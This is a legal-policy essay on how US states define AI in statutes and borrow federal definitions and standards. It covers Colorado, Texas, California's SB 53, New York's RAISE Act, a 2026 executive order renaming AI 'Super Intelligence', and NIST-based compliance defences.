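If every state adopted one definition, a company operating in thirty states could decide once which of its software counts as AI, and its lawyers could rely on rulings from all thirty in borderline cases. But the definition only determines which products a law might apply to, and Colorado and Texas show how much work remains after that.

The Texas act defines an AI system in the same words as Colorado's 2024 act, which Colorado has since repealed and replaced. The Colorado act's main duties fell on developers and "deployers" of high-risk systems, meaning systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" in one of eight areas, including jobs, housing, insurance and health care. Deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which covered unlawful differential impact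 as well as unlawful treatment. The Texas act has no such list of areas. Its deployers are people who deploy an AI system for use in the state, and they must not do so "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate". Under the act, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show intent.

A staffing agency with thirty employees might use screening software that unintentionally rejects older applicants far more often than younger ones. Under Colorado's 2024 act, the software would have been high-risk and the agency would have owed applicants reasonable care. Because it had fewer than fifty employees, the agency could have qualified for lighter paperwork if it did not feed its own data into the system. Rejected applicants would have had rights to an explanation and an appeal. In Texas, the software is also an AI system and the agency is also a deployer. The Texas act's applicability section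 sets no minimum size, so it covers the agency, but the agency has not broken the ban on discrimination because it did not intend to discriminate.

The exemptions differ as well. Colorado's included many kinds of everyday software, such as spell-checkers and firewalls. Texas's discrimination section instead exempts insurers that state insurance law already regulates for unfair discrimination, and treats a federally insured bank as compliant if it follows federal and state banking law.

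A broad definition of AI can reduce regulation in Texas as well as add to it. The 2025 act also amended the state's law on biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints, which requires companies to get consent before capturing them. That law now exempts the use of biometric data to develop or train AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify a particular person. The more software counts as AI, the wider this exemption becomes. Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law could work the same way, since it restricts the government's power to limit the use or development of AI. If Congress widened the federal definition and states followed it automatically, a company could gain a new duty under one section while losing an old one under another.

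Other laws that share definitions also differ in their requirements. California and New York define a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk in the same way, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's list *Enacted AI Legislation*. However, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Size thresholds also vary by subject. California's law on labelling AI-generated content applies to generative AI systems with more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users, according to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), whereas Colorado counted a deployer's employees.

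State income taxes stay comparable partly because most start from the same federal figure, but state AI laws have no federal baseline of duties. Sharing a definition of AI would be like the states agreeing on what "income" means but not on deductions, rates or who has to file.

### What else a definition depends on

The other defined terms in a law usually narrow or widen its definition of AI. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), maps these connections. It shows each defined term in a bill as a point, with an arrow to every other term that its definition uses. If many arrows point to a term, much of the bill relies on it.

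A mapping of the definitions in the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress, found that many relied on "individual", "deployer" and "covered algorithm". The bill defines nineteen terms, but artificial intelligence is not one of them, so a shared federal definition of AI would have had no effect on its scope. In a federal privacy bill with 60 defined terms, 36 other definitions relied on "individual" and 26 on "covered data".

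The method also finds circular definitions. In the civil rights bill, the definition of "process" relies on "personal data", which relies on "de-identified data", which relies on "process". The researchers could fix this loop by deleting a phrase. A loop in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit reports, has caused more trouble, because data brokers have used it to argue that some of the act's requirements don't apply to them.

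Both of the AI and privacy bills that the study mapped in detail are federal, so it does not measure how state laws are built. But Colorado's 2024 act shows the same dependence. It defined a "high-risk" system as one that made a consequential decision, and a consequential decision as one about a "consumer", which meant any Colorado resident. Texas defines a consumer as a resident acting "only in an individual or household context" and expressly excludes anyone acting in an employment context. If a legislature combined Colorado's list of decisions with Texas's definition of a consumer, the entry for employment would protect almost nobody, and job applicants would lose their protection even if every definition of AI in the bill matched the federal one exactly.

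State AI laws could also become more uniform if states adopted whole model bills, as many did for securities law. Pham and colleagues compared 1,804 AI-related bills with three models, from the software company Workday, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and the American Legislative Exchange Council. Only about two dozen closely matched any of them. The test required at least ten similar sentences, so it would have missed a bill that borrowed one definition. It also did not measure copying between states, such as Texas's copying from Colorado.

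### The size of the patchwork

Counts of state AI laws vary widely with what the counter includes. In 2023, lawmakers in at least 24 states introduced AI bills and at least 14 states passed laws or resolutions, according to NCSL figures in Route Fifty (2023). In the first half of 2025, 38 states adopted more than 100 AI laws, according to another NCSL count reported by Built In, a technology news site. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), from a firm that tracks legislation for business clients, counted 1,136 bills in that year's sessions, of which 136 had become law.

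MultiState defines "AI-related" broadly, and most of these measures do not regulate AI developers in general. About 30% of the bills in the ACLU and Brown collection create task forces or similar bodies. New York had the most state bills in that collection (176), followed by Massachusetts (119) and California (112). By contrast, a spring 2026 version of the *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker* lists only eight signed laws, in California, Colorado, New York, Texas and Utah.

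A company building a general-purpose product probably cares most about those eight, plus the laws for its own industry. The second group grows with each new narrow law, and *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) found that states moved in 2025 from sweeping frameworks toward narrower laws on subjects such as chatbots and health care.

Narrow laws rely less on a general definition of AI. Utah's consumer disclosure rules define generative AI as systems that are trained on data, interact with a person and produce unscripted outputs. Idaho's law defines it as any algorithm or model that creates content such as text or images. Florida's definition starts with the federal phrase about "human-defined objectives" and then refers to the synthetic content that a system can derive from its input data. Aligning these definitions with 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) would make the laws cover far more than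 their legislatures wanted.

Some legislatures have avoided the problem by not defining AI. MultiState's *What Is AI?* warned in 2023 that a broad definition could cover many long-established techniques, and gave New York as an example of another approach. To ban the sharing of sexual deepfakes, the state's lawmakers added "an image created or altered by digitization" to an existing statute against publishing intimate images without consent.

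## The 2026 federal order to rename AI and its effect on state laws

Congress has not amended the federal definition of AI since enacting it, but the White House now wants a new one. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". It also requires the president's science adviser to draft a legal definition of the new term for Congress to enact.

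### What the order changes

The renaming applies to official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other federal papers that are not statutes. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a further instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". The order sets no date for the change, and agencies don't have to rewrite anything they have already issued. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until an agency changes them in the usual way.

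For now, "Super Intelligence" means the same thing under the order as "artificial intelligence" did. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines it as the technologies "encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). The term therefore covers a program that recommends films, whereas AI companies usually use it for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities.

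Agencies have adopted the term "Super Intelligence" unevenly. On November 13, with every flight in the country grounded, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be responsible. He replied, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," according to *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). The State Department's page on Pax Silica, its initiative on the AI supply chain, introduces it as a flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. An Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence lists twelve projects and uses "AI" in describing half of them.

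Businesses will have to work with both terms. The privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* (2026) that federal agency papers may use "SI" while statutes, state laws, contracts and company policies keep using "AI". A compliance officer who searches a federal website for "artificial intelligence" could miss the newest guidance.

### The definition due in November

The order gave the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to submit draft legislation covering a federal definition of Super Intelligence and possible changes to existing statutory references to AI. No text seems to have become public by December 6. Kratsios may have finished the draft without anyone outside the administration seeing it, because it goes to the president and not directly to Congress.

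Lawyers are therefore guessing at the proposal's contents. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) looks for clues in a speech that Kratsios gave to the United Nations Security Council on September 23. He spoke of economic growth and scientific discovery, and argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation. The speech shows his position on regulation but gives little idea of which products a definition would include. Wiley expects the proposal to affect several other laws, including the CHIPS and Science Act and the statutes that authorize federal AI research and standards work.

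Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has already rejected the new name. In a post on December 1, he guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would use SI only for the most advanced language models, those at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". This implies a much narrower definition than the order's, which covers everything that now counts as AI.

Other members of Congress were using "superintelligence" in the narrower sense before the order. On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on "superintelligence", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as one type of AI. If Congress passed such a ban under the order's definition, it would outlaw film recommendations. The drafters of the new federal definition will have to choose between these meanings, and a state that has agreed in advance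 to follow Congress will get the one Congress picks.

### California's reply

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Executive Order N-10-26 the day after Trump's order. It requires state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ...". The announcement, the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), describes the name as permanent, but any later governor can revoke the order, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

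The order is mostly a political gesture, but it may have a small practical use. On the same day, Newsom signed several AI bills, including one that stops employers from relying only on AI to discipline or dismiss a worker. State officials will find such laws easier to explain and enforce if their forms and guidance use the same word as the statute.

The order does not change any definition in a California statute, because a governor cannot amend the state's code, just as the president cannot amend the federal one. California's legislators based their definition of AI on the OECD's text, so it will stay the same even if Congress amends 15 U.S.C. 9401(3).

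### Why the order cannot change a borrowed statute

The federal AI definition is part of an act of Congress. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* traces it to section 5002 of Public Law 116-283, the annual defence authorization act, dated January 1, 2021. Congress passed that act over Trump's veto in the last weeks of his first term. Changing the definition would require another act of Congress, either signed by the president or passed over a veto.

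An executive order instructs executive branch employees. It can change the terms the Commerce Department uses on its website, but it can't amend the United States Code.

A state may tie its law to federal law as closely as it can by giving AI the meaning in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), "including any later amendment". The order still did not change that state's law on September 29, because only Congress can amend that paragraph. The state's employers kept the same duties, and would have kept them even if every federal agency had stopped using the term "AI".

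Agency guidance is much more exposed to the order. A state might plausibly define AI by reference to NIST's "current glossary," since Oregon's task force pointed legislators to a NIST glossary. NIST can rewrite a glossary entry without a vote in Congress, and usually without asking for public comments first. It is also part of the executive branch, so the president's instructions on wording apply to it directly. According to Wiley, NIST has already posted a notice that it is working to adopt the new term in its communications.

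If NIST replaced its entry for "artificial intelligence" with one for "super intelligence", a judge would have to decide whether a state law that borrowed the old entry still had a definition. The judge would probably accept the new entry if the definition were the same. But NIST may also revise the definition when it renames the entry, and old versions of a web page are harder to find than old versions of a statute.

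Renaming AI in guidance can also change the guidance's scope. The White House budget office's 2025 memorandum on how agencies should use AI relies on the 2018 defence definition, which has five alternative tests. If the office reissued the memorandum with "SI", as the order defines it, in place of "AI", the 2020 text would replace the five tests. The memorandum might then no longer cover a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants, which arguably meets one of the five. In that case, a state law that adopts whatever definition the memorandum currently uses would also stop covering the spreadsheet, even though the revision appeared only to change a name.

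Federal regulations are less exposed to sudden change than guidance, because an agency must normally publish a proposed rule and take comments before amending a regulation. Attentive state officials therefore get some warning. A state that has to borrow from guidance can protect itself by naming the document's edition and date, as Pennsylvania did when it repaired its workers' compensation law.

### Four clauses and three acts of Congress

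The order could still affect state laws indirectly, if Congress enacts a new definition. Suppose four states pass the same law, which requires a business to tell people when it uses AI to deal with them, and each state defines AI with a different clause. One company sells four products in all four states:

- a résumé screener that learned from past hiring decisions
- a general assistant that gives advice on almost any subject
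- a booking agent that can only arrange travel but chooses its own intermediate steps
- an image generator that makes pictures for advertisements

Under the present federal text, the screener and the assistant count as AI, and the booking agent very probably does. It is doubtful whether the image generator does, because the text lists predictions, recommendations and decisions as outputs but not content. All four states therefore start with the same three products and the same doubt about the image generator.

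Congress might narrow paragraph (3) to systems that can perform a wide range of tasks, which would cover only the assistant. It might widen the paragraph to include generated content and goals that a system sets for itself, which would cover all four products. Or it might repeal the paragraph and define "super intelligence" in a new section elsewhere in the code, broadly enough to cover all four.

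| State clause | Congress narrows the definition | Congress widens it | Congress repeals it and defines a new term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied definition | The same three | The same three | The same three |
| Static reference | The same three | The same three | The same three |
| Dynamic reference | The assistant only | All four | A court decides: none, three or four |
| Undated reference | A court decides: three or one | A court decides: three or four | A court decides, probably the same three |

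In six of the twelve combinations, nothing changes. In two, the state's law changes on the day the federal act takes effect. In the other four, a judge has to decide whether the state's law changes.

If Congress narrowed the definition, an employer that runs 5,000 applicants a year through the résumé screener would still have to send 5,000 notices in the states with a copied definition or a static reference. It would have to send none in the state with a dynamic reference. In the state with an undated reference, its duty would depend on whether the courts treat the reference as static. Until someone sues, only the more cautious employers there will keep sending notices.

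If Congress widened the definition by adding "content", the image generator would clearly become AI in the state with a dynamic reference. The change might also affect the state that copied the old definition, because lawyers could use it as evidence of what the old words meant. The company could argue that Congress would not have needed to add "content" if the old words already included it, so the copied definition must leave out the image generator. The state would reply that Congress was only removing a doubt. A judge could accept either argument.

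A repeal causes the most trouble for the dynamic reference. The clause adopts later amendments, but it is far from clear that deleting a paragraph and defining a different term elsewhere counts as amending it. A court that read the clause literally would find no definition, and the disclosure duty would cover none of the four products. Another court could keep the last version in force, as Hartnett suggests for repealed references, or treat the new section as the successor and include all four. Most judges would probably avoid the literal reading, because legislatures do not pass disclosure laws intending Congress to cancel them. Adding "or any successor provision" to the clause would help, though the parties could still argue about whether a definition of super intelligence succeeds one of AI.

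An undated reference does better after the repeal because, under the traditional rule, it keeps the federal definition as it stood when the state enacted its law. The law therefore still covers the same three products. An undated reference has the same problem as a dynamic one only in states whose interpretation acts extend to federal law.

The table also assumes that the state's courts accept a dynamic reference. In Arizona or Pennsylvania, a judge might strike down the clause, which could also invalidate the disclosure duty. The company would then not owe notices for any of its products, even if Congress had just widened the definition.

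Even if Congress only changed the name, it could disrupt state laws that cite the federal definition by paragraph number. The definitions in section 9401 are in alphabetical order. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and moved the entry to its new alphabetical place, the later paragraphs would move up, and paragraph (3) would define "community college". No judge would hold that a state AI law that cites only paragraph (3) now regulates community colleges, but someone would have to pay a lawyer to establish that. A clause that quotes the term and cites the whole section is safer than one that cites only the paragraph number.

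### Whether a state should follow Congress

Copied definitions do not change when the federal text does. Tennessee and Maryland copied a list of outputs that omits content, as did Mississippi in 2026, more than two years after the OECD added "content" to its own definition. If Congress corrected the federal text, each of these states would need its own bill to match it, and some legislatures meet rarely; Texas's holds a regular session only every other year. States with a dynamic reference would all get the correction on the same day, and a company could continue to check each product against one definition instead of thirty. A state that disliked the new text could still reject it, much as 21 states declined the federal tax deduction for tips.

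On the other side, Congress wrote 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) to organize federal research, and it may amend the paragraph for reasons unrelated to job applicants. In the worked example, 5,000 people a year lost their notices in the state with a dynamic reference, although nobody in Congress or the state legislature had voted on notices. When Congress sets out to displace a state law, the state's representatives can notice and oppose the attempt, but they are much less likely to notice a new definition in a research bill. People who want less regulation have the same reason to worry, since a wider federal definition would impose state duties on companies that no state legislator had considered.

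For now, states seem better off using their own wording, mainly because Congress has been slow to update its definition. Congress has not changed the text since January 2021, even after ChatGPT was released and the OECD revised its own definition, so a state that tracked the federal text would have received no improvements. The first official push for a new text came from the 2026 order to rename AI.

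A state that copies the federal definition can still track changes to it. Maryland's comptroller has 60 days to report on each federal tax amendment, and a legislature could ask its attorney general for a similar report whenever Congress amends section 9401. The report would take little work because it would cover only one section and need no revenue estimate. Legislators could then vote on whether to adopt the new wording.

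## Federal standards as a way to comply: California, New York, Texas and Colorado

A state can also let a company satisfy a state duty, or gain a defence if the state sues, by meeting a federal standard. The legislature still writes its own definitions and duties, and the federal text affects only how a company can comply with them. California and New York take this approach to reports of serious AI incidents. Their laws contain a designation clause, under which a state official decides whether complying with a given federal rule satisfies the state reporting duty. Texas has a compliance defence, which protects a company that follows a named standard. Colorado had one too, until it replaced its 2024 act.

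### Incident reports in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) regulates "frontier developers", the companies that train the largest AI models. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Examples include the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters it learned in training) if it results in an injury, and loss of control over a model if it results in a death. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

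When Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, his statement referred to "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The designation clause prepares for a federal reporting rule that may come later. It works in five steps:

1. The federal text has to qualify. It can be a statute, a regulation or a guidance document, but its reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to California.
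2. The Office of Emergency Services may designate the federal text by adopting a regulation. Nothing obliges the office to do so.
3. A developer that wants to use the federal route declares this to the office.
4. From then on, meeting the federal standard counts as meeting California's reporting duty, and failing to meet it violates California law.
5. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation. The office must revoke it if the federal text stops meeting the conditions in the first step.

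The fourth step can leave a developer worse off. For example, if the office designates a federal rule that requires reports within five days, a developer that has declared it will follow that rule breaks California law by reporting on the ninth day. A competitor that made no declaration and reports to the state on the same day complies. If the late developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers.

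The clause can also make voluntary federal guidance enforceable. Guidance documents are usually not binding, but once the office designates one and a developer declares that it will follow it, California's attorney general can take action if the developer doesn't. Developers may accept that in exchange for a single reporting procedure.

California may learn about fewer incidents as a result. The federal rule need not require a report to the state, so the office could hear nothing about incidents that developers report only to federal authorities. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which would omit these incidents.

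The federal route covers only incident reporting. A large developer still has to publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, whatever the office designates.

### California's yearly review of its definitions

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider, among other things, whether a company could tell, before training a model, that the law would apply to it.

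If a federal law or regulation has defined a similar threshold, the department "shall align with" that definition as far as it is consistent with the act's purposes. The department must also consider federal guidance and international standards, but it does not have to align with them. It sends its recommendations to the legislature, and the definitions stay the same until legislators pass a bill.

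The review therefore warns legislators about federal changes without adopting any of them, much like the Maryland comptroller's reports on tax amendments. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law "lacks updateability" because the yearly review ends in a report. The group wants any federal law to let agencies set and enforce standards. That would be quicker, but officials would then decide what companies must do. Legislators can ignore a report, but they would know about the federal changes they were declining to adopt.

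The review does not cover the act's definition of an "artificial intelligence model", which follows the OECD's wording. If Congress defined superintelligence, the act would not direct the department to compare that definition with California's definition of AI. The department would have to consider the new federal law only if it also set a threshold for the largest models.

### New York's version

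New York copied much of the wording of its RAISE Act from California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced much of the text. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, defined a large developer partly as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing for training. The amended act, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), uses California's test of $500 million in revenue.

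The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a new office within the Department of Financial Services will run it. The act's designation clause, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), is nearly identical to California's. The main addition requires a developer using the federal route to send the New York office a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to federal authorities. This closes the gap in California's clause with almost no extra work for the developer.

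New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of having enough facts to reasonably believe it did. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the law "another unique state standard". The deadline also affects which federal rules could qualify. California could designate a federal rule with a seven-day deadline, since that is stricter than its own 15 days, but New York probably could not, since seven days is more than twice as long as its 72 hours. A rule with a 48-hour deadline could satisfy both states if it was also strict enough about imminent dangers. A developer could then follow one federal procedure in both states, even though the states' own deadlines would still differ.

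From 2028, New York's office must publish a yearly report that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any". The act does not require the office to align definitions with federal law. If Congress adopted its own threshold for frontier models, California's department would normally have to recommend adopting it, while New York's office could leave it out of the report. The two states could then have different thresholds.

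### A threshold that outlived its source

Both states define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A cluster of chips performing 5 × 10^19 operations a second would take about 23 days to perform that many.

The threshold comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training very large models, and to define and update which models counted. Until the department issued its definition, the threshold was 10^26 operations. Neither state copied the order's lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

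President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but the number had already appeared in SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and set up a working group on frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). SB 53 became law eight months after the revocation, and New York's amended act followed in 2026. Both laws use the number, which the federal government had meant as a stopgap, to determine which companies they cover.

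California and New York copied the threshold into their own statutes, so it stays in place even if a president revokes the federal order it came from. If a state had instead passed a law in 2024 covering models "subject to reporting under" the Biden order, a judge would have had to decide in 2025 whether the law still covered anyone.

The states also added a rule, absent from the order, that the count includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other major modification. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's first training run and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts the model over the threshold, although neither stage alone would.

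The drawback is that nobody in the federal government maintains the number any more. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a newer model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could be more capable than an older one trained with twice as many, yet under both laws only the older one would be a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, 10^25, to presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and California's department has to take international thresholds into account. The EU threshold seems to be the first thing for the department to look at in its review.

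### The defences in Texas and Colorado

Texas and Colorado used the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST published in 2023 to help organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. NIST added a companion, the Generative AI Profile, in July 2024.

The Texas Legislature put its defence in the enforcement section of the 2025 act. A defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers its own violation in one of four ways:

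- feedback from a developer, deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the defendant "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, or with another recognised framework

NIST's text matters only to a company that bases its defence on an internal review. A company whose testers find that its chatbot encourages users to harm themselves can claim the defence without having followed any framework. If a manager finds the same problem during an internal review, the company must also show that it substantially complied with NIST's profile or another framework.

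The defence does not itself require the company to fix the problem. A separate clause gives every company 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies it, so the defence matters most when the company misses that deadline or cannot cure the violation. If a court finds a violation uncurable, the penalty is between $80,000 and $200,000.

Colorado's 2024 act was more demanding. Under the text published by FindLaw, a company using the defence had to discover the violation, cure it, and be "otherwise in compliance with" the "latest version" of NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), or with an equivalent framework. These conditions applied however the company found the violation. The defence also borrowed a federal definition, because it recognised red teaming only as NIST defines or uses the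 term.

The act also used the framework in a compulsory rule. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), deployers of high-risk systems had to run a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" the latest NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, or any framework the attorney general designated. Reasonableness also depended on the deployer's size and the sensitivity of its data. A deployer that ignored all of this would have broken the law, whereas a Texas company that ignores NIST loses only one possible defence.

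"Most recent version" and "latest version" are dynamic references to a guidance document. They are hard to read as static because they nearly match "most recent edition," which Pennsylvania's supreme court refused to read as the edition in force when the legislature voted. But neither state specified the date on which a version must be the latest.

Suppose NIST publishes a new profile on March 1, and on March 10 a Texas company's internal review discovers a violation from February. The company had followed the old profile closely. Its lawyers could argue that the version current in February should count, or that the company should not lose its defence after only nine days. The attorney general could reply that the defence depends on how the company discovered the violation, and that the discovery came after the new version was published. The statute has no transition period, so the company's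 best protection may be the word "substantially", or the option of relying on another recognised framework.

### NIST's revisions

This problem could soon arise. A notice on NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) calls the framework a "living document" and, as of August 2026, said a revision was in progress. The notice adds that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

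Those instructions concern the main framework, while Texas's defence refers to the Generative AI Profile, so revising only the framework would not change the defence. But NIST may well revise the profile to match, because it covers risks such as harmful bias, threats to the integrity of information and environmental impacts. A shorter profile would make the defence easier to qualify for, and the attorney general could penalise fewer violations, without the Texas legislature voting on the change.

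NIST is also writing new profiles, and in January 2026 it held a workshop on a preliminary draft of one for cybersecurity and AI. That profile would be separate from the one Texas names, though a company might present the final text as another recognised framework.

A revision of NIST's framework could have done more damage in Colorado, where the 2024 act was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination. If NIST had removed material on bias along with the references to diversity, a deployer that skipped bias testing could have pointed out that the latest version no longer called for it. The attorney general could have designated a stricter framework, but nothing in the act let the attorney general remove NIST's from the list. The deployer would still have owed the separate duty of reasonable care. It is unclear how much NIST will remove, because it could drop the word "diversity" and keep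 everything about testing for bias.

### What Colorado kept

On May 14, 2026, Governor Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI act, whose duties the legislature had already postponed from February to the end of June 2026. The new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

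Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* lists what the legislature removed: the duty of reasonable care, the compulsory risk programme, the yearly impact assessments, every reference to algorithmic discrimination, and the defences. Losing the defences probably matters little to companies, since most of the duties they limited are gone too and the new law still gives companies a right to cure violations.

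The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), also drops the OECD's definition of AI. It regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes a score, ranking, prediction or other output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about a person. Its duties apply when the output materially influences an important decision, such as hiring or lending. The bill excludes spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning, so it probably doesn't cover an employer who scores job applicants with a simple spreadsheet formula and then reads the results.

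Companies must tell people when they use such technology. After an adverse decision, they have 30 days to explain the technology's role, and the person can ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. These duties are the new law's closest equivalent to the 2024 act's rights to an explanation and an appeal.

Colorado also still lets compliance with federal law satisfy a state duty, but only for certain notices. Federal credit law often requires a lender that rejects a borrower to send a notice. That notice also satisfies Colorado's requirement if it contains what Colorado requires, so the lender can add a brief statement that it used automated technology and send one letter instead of two. Schools and colleges can give their notices through the procedures they already use under FERPA, the federal law on student records.

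Under both clauses, federal law mainly supplies the form or channel of a notice, and Colorado law determines what people have a right to know. The attorney general must adopt rules on the details by January 1, 2027, and the rules may include guidance on how state disclosures fit with federal ones. *Colorado Automated Decision Making Law Enforcement Liability and Exceptions*, from the risk and insurance publisher IRMI, notes that the attorney general must first take written comments and hold at least one public hearing. Colorado has replaced a standard that NIST could revise with one that the attorney general sets through public rulemaking.

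### How the designs stand up to the delegation objection

The effect of a federal change depends on the role the state has given to the federal text.

| State provision | If the federal text becomes weaker | If the federal text becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Designation clause (California, New York) | It still counts until the state office revokes the designation | Developers that declared for it must meet it or withdraw |
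| Compliance defence (Texas) | The defence is easier to earn | The defence is harder to earn, with no transition period |
| Compulsory programme (Colorado, 2024) | A weaker programme could have passed as reasonable | Deployers would probably have had to do more |
| Copied 10^26 threshold (California, New York) | No effect | No effect |

The designation clauses should survive most challenges under the state nondelegation doctrine. A federal rule counts only after a state office has adopted a regulation, which gives voters an official to hold responsible and state courts something to review. Jim Rossi recommended both safeguards for dynamic references. The statutes also set a minimum that the federal rule must meet, and if a federal agency weakens its reporting rule below that minimum, the rule must lose its designation in California and New York. Pennsylvania's court objected that the AMA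 had no such limit and could have written any formula it liked.

If the office does nothing, the state's own rule stays in force. In the Washington drug case, by contrast, a federal change created a state crime because the pharmacy board did not act. These offices can only accept or reject a federal text, so they have less discretion than the Texas health commissioner, who used a power to object to federal drug scheduling to write a stricter state rule.

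After designation, though, if a federal agency extended its deadline from five days to sixty, developers that had declared for the federal rule could arguably rely on the longer deadline until the California office revoked its designation. SB 53 requires the office to revoke it but sets no time limit and assigns nobody to watch for amendments. The designating regulation could solve this by ending the designation automatically whenever the federal rule changed.

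New York's constitution raises a further question because it forbids an act from incorporating an existing law without inserting the text. The RAISE Act names no existing federal law, and any designation would come later, by regulation. The act also differs from the law in *Darweger*, which applied industry codes to every business automatically. Under the RAISE Act, the office decides whether to designate a rule, and each developer can choose whether to use it.

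The Texas defence relies on a NIST profile that the agency can change at any time without review by a state official, so on paper it transfers power more completely. But NIST cannot create a duty for anyone in Texas, since a company can ignore the profile and still obey the law. A challenge is also unlikely because few people would have a reason to bring one. In *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham*, patients attacked Michigan's defence for approved drugs because it blocked their lawsuits. Private individuals cannot sue under the Texas act, a defendant would want to keep the defence, and the attorney general would have to argue that a Texas statute is unconstitutional.

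If the Texas law were challenged, the Michigan ruling would help the state only partly. Michigan relied on the FDA's finding about each drug, but NIST does not examine companies' systems, so a Texas judge would have to apply its guidance to the facts, which is closer to importing an outside rule. The Texas law also accepts "another nationally or internationally recognized" framework, which brings in private bodies such as ISO, and Texas courts are stricter about delegations to private bodies than to government agencies. Even so, letting a private body's guide help a company avoid a penalty seems to do little harm.

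Colorado's law carried the most risk because it required deployers to have a programme and measured that programme against the latest texts of a federal agency and a private organisation. In this respect it resembled the Pennsylvania law on impairment ratings. It was less rigid, though, because the word "considering" meant that a deployer did not have to follow NIST in every detail.

Pennsylvania's solution of naming a specific edition would also work for a rule based on NIST's guidance. If Texas tied its defence to the July 2024 profile, a White House instruction to NIST would not change it, though the defence would gradually become outdated.

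## Consumer and credit law: who interprets and enforces borrowed federal terms

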